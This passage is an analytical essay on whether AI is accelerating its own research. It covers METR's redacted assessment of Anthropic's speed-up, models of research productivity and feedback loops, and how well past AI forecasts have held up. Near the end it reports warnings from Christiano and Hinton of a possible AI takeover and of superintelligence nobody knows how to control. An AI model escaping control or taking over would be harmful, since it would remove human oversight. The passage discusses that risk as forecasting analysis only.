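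Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and METR was allowed to say when it did. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see why METR thinks so because the analysis of possible bottlenecks was removed. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

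Secrecy can hide how close a company thinks it is to a warning threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of risk. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it also said the estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the warning threshold.

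Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the assessment came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A story about self-improving AI might well attract investors. But Anthropic also has an incentive not to report a high estimate, because it would bring the company closer to its own safety threshold.

### From lines of code to research progress

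Companies also publish simpler figures, such as the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software, according to Salvaggio. By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), a report on the company's securities filing. The share is now near its maximum, so it gives little information about what happens next.

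The share of research that Claude leads has more room to rise. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that this share, under human supervision, was below 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. The estimates are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic about sudden change from AI, praised the company for publishing its chart of the estimates but thought readers had read too much into it. He pointed out that the chart's highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, still stood at zero. He also expects that once AI can do everything people know how to specify as a task, people will spend their time on the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and still essential.

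Many teams at software companies now have AI write almost all their code. Narayanan says they release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much better the software has become for its users.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out how much research progress a given increase in code might bring. (He stresses that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.) Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa treats a researcher's output, Y, as a combination of code, C, and everything else, E, such as thinking and writing:

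Y = C^β E^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. He assumes β is one half. If C rises eightfold and E stays the same, Y rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Kwa found that the overall gain from AI hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive. That would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would have spent most of their day coding, and a speed-up of about five times would explain the same output. The overall gain is between 2.75 and 2.91 times in both cases. This is partly luck, since the larger coding speed-up and the poorer substitution offset each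 other almost exactly when code output rises by about 7.4 times.

Research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If computing power is fixed, multiplying labour by 2.83 multiplies the speed of research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The table applies the same two steps to other figures for code.

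| Increase in code | Researcher's output | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12.4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

The first row adjusts for AI writing longer programs than people would for the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote about 1.83 times as much code per task, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6 times. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4.

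The last row uses a newer figure from Infobae, which reports that each Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The lucky cancellation in Kwa's calculation no longer holds at 45. If code is a fairly poor substitute for other work, the researcher's output rises 3.7 times instead of 6.7, and research speeds up about twofold. That is closer to METR's measurement, but it would mean that AI had made an hour of coding about 550 times as productive, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that much of the new code has little value.

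Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now ask AI for things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching a long-running program. They may also write code because it has become more fun. A product developer made a similar comment on Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong, saying their team can now test ideas faster and more cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before.

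### Why staff estimates can mislead

Anthropic employees' estimates of their own speed-up are much higher than the measured change in the company's pace. In a March 2026 survey, the staff's median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. In informal emoji polls on the company's chat system in October, the average was about twelvefold. Brinsa notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

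The estimates differ partly because people are estimating different things. Even if everyone at Anthropic really produced 12 times as much, research on the same computers would be only about four times as fast by Greenblatt's rule. A researcher can also set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait weeks for the training run.

People also misjudge their own speed. METR's early-2025 experiment randomly selected which tasks open-source software developers could use AI on. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic now. But even experts can easily overestimate the gain by counting a job that AI does in five minutes instead of an hour as a twelvefold speedup, even if nobody would have done the job without AI.

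The wording of a survey matters too. Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent answering it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

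### Time horizons in tests and at work

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, is based on how models perform on tasks, not on anyone's opinion of AI. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning they completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

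These results come mostly from software tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that need more judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a normal part of AI research, so this is a gap in what the models can do, though METR sees them improving on tasks that are hard to score.

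Inside companies, the horizon seems to be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch index. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

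If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would lag the tests by only about a year and a half, since 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, and staff may have begun giving the models harder and vaguer jobs as the models improved, which would hold the measured horizon down. Still, anyone using METR's horizon to predict when research will be automated needs to explain this difference.

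### Naam's calculation

Naam (2026) accepts that AI helps to improve AI but argues that the effect is far too weak to cause runaway improvement. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, a guest essay published in September on the economist Noah Smith's blog, he writes that this feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

The figure rests on the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, which divides the loop into links, such as the one from better AI to more productive research. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in its output when its input changes by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is at least 1. Naam's estimate therefore amounts to a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The product can be this low even when no single elasticity is, since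 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 multiply to 0.16.

To see what such a loop does, suppose that a bigger computing budget makes AI 1 per cent better. With a loop of strength s, the better AI then adds another s per cent, that improvement adds s² per cent, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

At a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the original 1 per cent grows to between 1.11 and 1.25 per cent, so AI helps, but progress still depends on human input. The total is 2 per cent at 0.5 and 10 per cent at 0.9, and it has no limit at 1. A loop with a strength below 1 can therefore speed up progress a great deal without sustaining itself.

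Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is currently too weak, but their estimate is closer to the threshold than Naam's. They estimate that research productivity rises by 9 per cent per index point, against the 15 per cent required, which gives the loop a strength of 0.6. Computing power could explain much of the gap between the two estimates. The 9 per cent is based on engineers' reports about their own work. If labour supplies only a third of research effort, as spending at the leading companies suggests, the strength falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

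Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that impressive benchmark scores translate into much smaller gains in real work. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Smith introduced the essay as cogent but dependent on many assumptions. He has since questioned, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), whether the debate about AI safety should centre on an explosion.

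METR's assessment, which came out six weeks later, undermines one of Naam's arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration. His view was reasonable given the evidence from public models, but unreleased models did show signs of acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

It does not refute his main calculation, though. For the loop to reach the threshold, each point of improvement on the index must raise the pace of research by about 15 per cent. If AI alone multiplied Anthropic's pace by 1.6, the loop would have reached the threshold only if the models had improved by little more than three points. They almost certainly improved by more. Doubling training efficiency is worth about 4.5 points, so if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumed, it adds about six points a year even without bigger training runs. On these rough numbers, the loop's strength is about 0.5 at most, which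 is well above Naam's range but well short of 1.

### A faster pace or a loop that feeds itself

A week after the assessment appeared, Davidson (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He changed his mind a lot about how soon AI will be able to do all AI research, but only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating without more computers.

He assessed each link in the loop separately. The link from better models to research labour was stronger than he had thought, because moderately better models had made that labour much more productive. The link from labour to total research effort was harder to judge. A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views of how much computing power limits research, but a shortage could still start to slow research later. Some new methods may also work only in ever larger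 training runs. The link from effort to better models looked slightly stronger, because some recent progress had been easy to make, notably with reinforcement learning.

A yearly average can't distinguish between these possibilities. In the invented example below, a company's models gain 5 index points every half-year until something changes.

| Period | One-time jump | Lasting faster pace | Pace still rising |
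|---|---|---|---|
| Each half-year before the change | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First half-year after | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Second half-year after | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Third half-year after | 5 | 10 | 18 |

In all three cases, the models gain 20 points in the first year after the change, twice as many as in the year before. METR's factor of 1.9 comes from the same kind of before-and-after comparison. Results from the newest internal models are evidence against a one-time jump, but it will take several more models to tell whether the faster pace is steady or still rising.

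Even a rising pace would not prove that the loop sustains itself. The pace might be rising because staff are still learning to use the tools, or because the company is hiring more people and buying more computers. The speed-up could then level off once everyone used AI for everything it could do. Ruling this out would require measuring what a better model adds when the people and the computing power stay the same.

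A company could measure how much a better model speeds up AI research by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others. It would give the teams equal computing budgets and compare how much each group improved a model after three months. Dividing the difference by the gap between the two models on the index would give the gain per point, which the company could compare with the 15 per cent required for a self-sustaining loop. Repeating the experiment with each generation would show whether the gain was growing or shrinking. METR has found that developers are now so unwilling to work without AI that it can no longer run the kind of trial it ran in 2025, but they might agree to use a model that is only a few months old.

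The time between generations also matters, as does the share of research that AI completes without a person choosing the direction. Cunningham and colleagues have published a wish list of measurements that they think companies could share. Anthropic already showed METR much of the relevant data. It explained the redactions by saying that the details could help competitors, and the same reason may well apply to the most useful items on such a list.

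## How well forecasters and experts have predicted AI

Outsiders who can't see the companies' private figures have to rely largely on forecasts, and many AI forecasts are now old enough to check. Good made the first dated forecast of the singularity in 1965, when he predicted that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast failed. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has about four years left. Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, have not arrived yet.

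Vinge and Kurzweil were unusual in expecting human-level AI so soon. As late as 2022, the typical AI researcher thought machines would not outperform people at every task until about 2060. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Vinge and Kurzweil, who relied mainly on trends in computer hardware, will have made forecasts decades more accurate than the specialists' were. They could still have been wrong about how it would be built, since Kurzweil expected engineers to do it mainly by copying the brain.

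### Kurzweil's score

Kurzweil has also made many smaller predictions, and claims that 86 per cent of them came true. According to an article quoted by the software engineer Dan Luu, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78 per cent. Luu disputes the claim. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, he says his 2022 review of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, found them generally wrong in both their predictions and reasoning.

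Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, asked volunteers to grade predictions that Kurzweil had published in 1999. They judged about half of the predictions for 2009 right and half wrong. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong called him an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He considered the record acceptable because the predictions were not simple yes-or-no questions, and getting even 30 per cent right would be much better than chance.

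The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements. About half of their grades were a plain "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Everyone rejected the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through people's glasses or lenses. The two best-scoring predictions were that there would still be a human underclass and that privacy would still be a major political issue.

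The scores differ partly because Kurzweil's wording leaves so much open to interpretation. The volunteers disagreed most about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also criticized his predictions as hard to score. The scores also depend on the date of grading. His prediction that most lessons and meetings would take place remotely was false in 2019 but true a year later because of a pandemic. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* explains that Luu, unlike Armstrong, wanted to know which methods of prediction work, so he would not be impressed by a lucky guess based on bad reasoning.

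Many of Kurzweil's wrong predictions were about products that people could have used but didn't want. These errors reflect his understanding of consumers more than his forecasts of computing power, so they are fairly weak evidence against his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. They are stronger evidence against his prediction that humans will merge with machines in the 2030s, because that depends on people choosing to connect their brains to computers.

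### Always about twenty years away

Some data support Bostrom's joke that AI is always two decades away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

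Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read the column's label, "expert authority", as meaning that the person was an expert. Good and Kurzweil each appeared as both an expert and a non-expert, because they had given their reasons on only some occasions. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures by group.

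| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but the groups clearly differ. People who think general AI is close are more likely to spend their careers on it, so their optimism may have led them to become experts, rather than the other way around.

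Forecasts made before the late 1980s that human-level AI was about twenty years away had all failed by the time the paper came out, but later ones could still be right. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, anyone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right, though perhaps with no better reasons than people who made the same forecast in 1970.

### Surveys of researchers

Collections of published predictions overrepresent people with exciting views, who are more likely to publish them. Surveys avoid this problem. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of experts about "high-level machine intelligence". The median expert gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

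Later surveys were much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions were nearly identical to those in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the answers are comparable. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the year after ChatGPT came out, that date moved to 2047.

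The same survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. VentureBeat reported the answer as 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. Researchers presumably read "occupation" differently, perhaps as a whole job with its responsibilities and human contact. The gap between the two dates is far larger than any change from one survey to the next.

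The summary date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then merge the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose five researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 95, 90, 40, 30 and 20 per cent. Averaging these gives 55 per cent, which puts the even-odds date before 2047, while taking the median gives 40 per cent, which puts it later.

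A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked researchers when they expected human-level AI. Those it had not contacted before gave a combined date of 2060, almost the same as the 2058 the paper gives for the 2016 survey. But those who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, so they now expected human-level AI in 57 years instead of 46.

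The newest large survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts of world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the round of April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms about nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

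| Date of survey | What researchers or experts forecast | Date for an even chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040 to 2050 | about 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | Every task | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Every task | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |
| 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

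The last row assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. A 50% chance overall corresponds to a 62.5% chance under that assumption. The experts' answers imply a 75% chance by 2065 under the same assumption, which puts the overall 50% date at roughly 2057. Experts in spring 2026 therefore did not expect AGI any sooner than those in 2023 did, despite three years of fast progress, although the definitions and the people were different.

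*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists as one weakness of these surveys that people who expect AI to matter may also be more willing to answer them. This bias would make the surveys too optimistic. But on questions whose answers are now known, researchers have mostly been too pessimistic.

### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists make predictions and try to persuade each other. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent, according to the institute's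 *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

One surprise proves little, since someone who gives 2.3 per cent to each of a hundred events should expect two or three of them to happen. But forecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. Across the olympiad and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists 24.6 per cent.

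The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so general caution about technology does not explain their AI forecasts. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a rule that simply extended the current trend, although the median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Such rules would do badly at a turning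 point, as von Foerster's population curve did.

### Eighteen months of faster progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He had been more optimistic than most of the expert panel, but on several measures he still predicted much slower progress than occurred.

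| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
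| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The last row shows the biggest miss, a median date that was wrong by about 28 years. It comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers, and the question was about long-unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. In the first year of the expert panel, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

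Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a low score roughly doubles at each step, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is followed by rises to about 8 and 16, but someone who expects the same percentage-point gain each time would predict 6 and 8.

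The expert panel made a similar mistake in the spring of 2026. Its median forecasts for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. The median expert did not expect the horizon to reach 8 hours until 2030. If it doubled at half the speed METR has since reported for its main measure, it would pass 8 hours in the spring of 2027.

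Todd's defence of AI company leaders is less convincing. He says that treating their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. But in December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and on any ordinary reading it did not. Company leaders' statements in January 2025 implied a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which also notes that their definition of AGI was unclear. Without a clear definition, such a forecast is hard to prove wrong.

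Some sceptics have done worse. In November 2024 Ed Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Luu points out that Meta's revenue rose 22 per cent that year and 22 per cent the next.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. People have underestimated what AI can do in tests, but so far they haven't underestimated how much it would change ordinary life.

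### How *AI 2027* has held up

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes, with dates and numbers, how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July put the figure at about 75 per cent.

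Actual progress matched some of the scenario's predictions much more closely than others. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software test used for the Darwin Gödel Machine, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as predicted.

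The overall score depends on how these results are combined. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while treating each one separately gives an average of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The time horizon has moved at 66 per cent of the pace of the curve the group first published, but that curve contained an error. Compared with a central path from the group's model at the time, the pace is 104 per cent. The group also marked its own work, as Kurzweil did, though it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check.

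At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated programming to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

These dates soon moved earlier. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by that date. Five days after METR's report, they all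 expected that a company would probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers at some point in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks they moved too far. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that a faster pace of AI research is evidence about the automation of AI research, but not about whether a system that automates it would soon excel at everything else. People who expect a long delay usually expect it between those two stages, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

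Forecasters often revise their predictions in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that in 2025 Todd was the only forecaster in its collection to move his predicted date for AGI earlier. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next change, because anyone who expects to shorten their forecast next month has a reason to shorten it today. But people who read the same news will naturally move together, so a shared shift doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. For the same reason, ten forecasters who agree may provide little more evidence than one.

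### What researchers expect of an intelligence explosion

Most surveys ask about a level of ability, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about the automation of AI research in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers, including seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

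Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, beginning with programming, while university researchers more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what research to do, and many expected the second to be harder for AI. Even those who thought an explosion possible disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would be.

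Each camp had an explanation for the other's view. One researcher who had left a leading company said that people inside the labs had watched several rounds of sceptical arguments turn out false. A university researcher said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies need to impress investors. All of these explanations could be true, so the disagreement doesn't show which side knows more.

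The study can't show how common these views are, either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through recommendations and personal contacts, so people who took the idea seriously were probably more likely to be included. One prediction has already held up fairly well. Half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and METR's assessment a year later relied on models that Anthropic had not released.

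Some warnings have since become much more urgent. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the use of human feedback to train AI, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano said on a podcast that month that he thought a takeover was possible within six to 12 months. According to Forbes Australia, Hinton said at the lectures that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

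Christiano and Hinton know the technology extremely well, which is a good reason to listen to their account of how things could go wrong but a weaker reason to trust their dates. "High risk" is also hard to score because it could mean a 30 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. Three years without a takeover would make the first forecast only slightly wrong but the second badly wrong.

### From benchmarks to an unprecedented event

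The best evidence on whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run questions comes from the 2022 tournament, whose participants also estimated the chance of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on these long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the risks, so consulting them doesn't settle the argument. Short-run skill may still help with long-run questions, but nobody yet knows which long-run answers are right.

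Better forecasters may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems now do about as well as superforecasters on a test that includes questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, responded to earlier claims of this kind in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, arguing that people and AI together will get the best results. Whether they are people, AI systems or both, the forecasters learn their skill on events with many precedents and quick results, and an intelligence explosion has neither.

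People have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI improves on benchmark tasks with checkable answers, so a forecast that relies on slow progress there deserves suspicion. An intelligence explosion would also require AI to take over the harder parts of research, and the returns to that research would have to stay high. Nobody has a record of predicting either. Moving every forecast date earlier to correct for past pessimism would assume that people underestimate progress on these steps too.

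A single event can also count more heavily against one forecaster than another. Suppose one person gives a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, and another gives 5 per cent. If it arrives by then, the result favours the first person by 10 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the second by only 95 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1, and the first can reasonably move the prediction to 2028.
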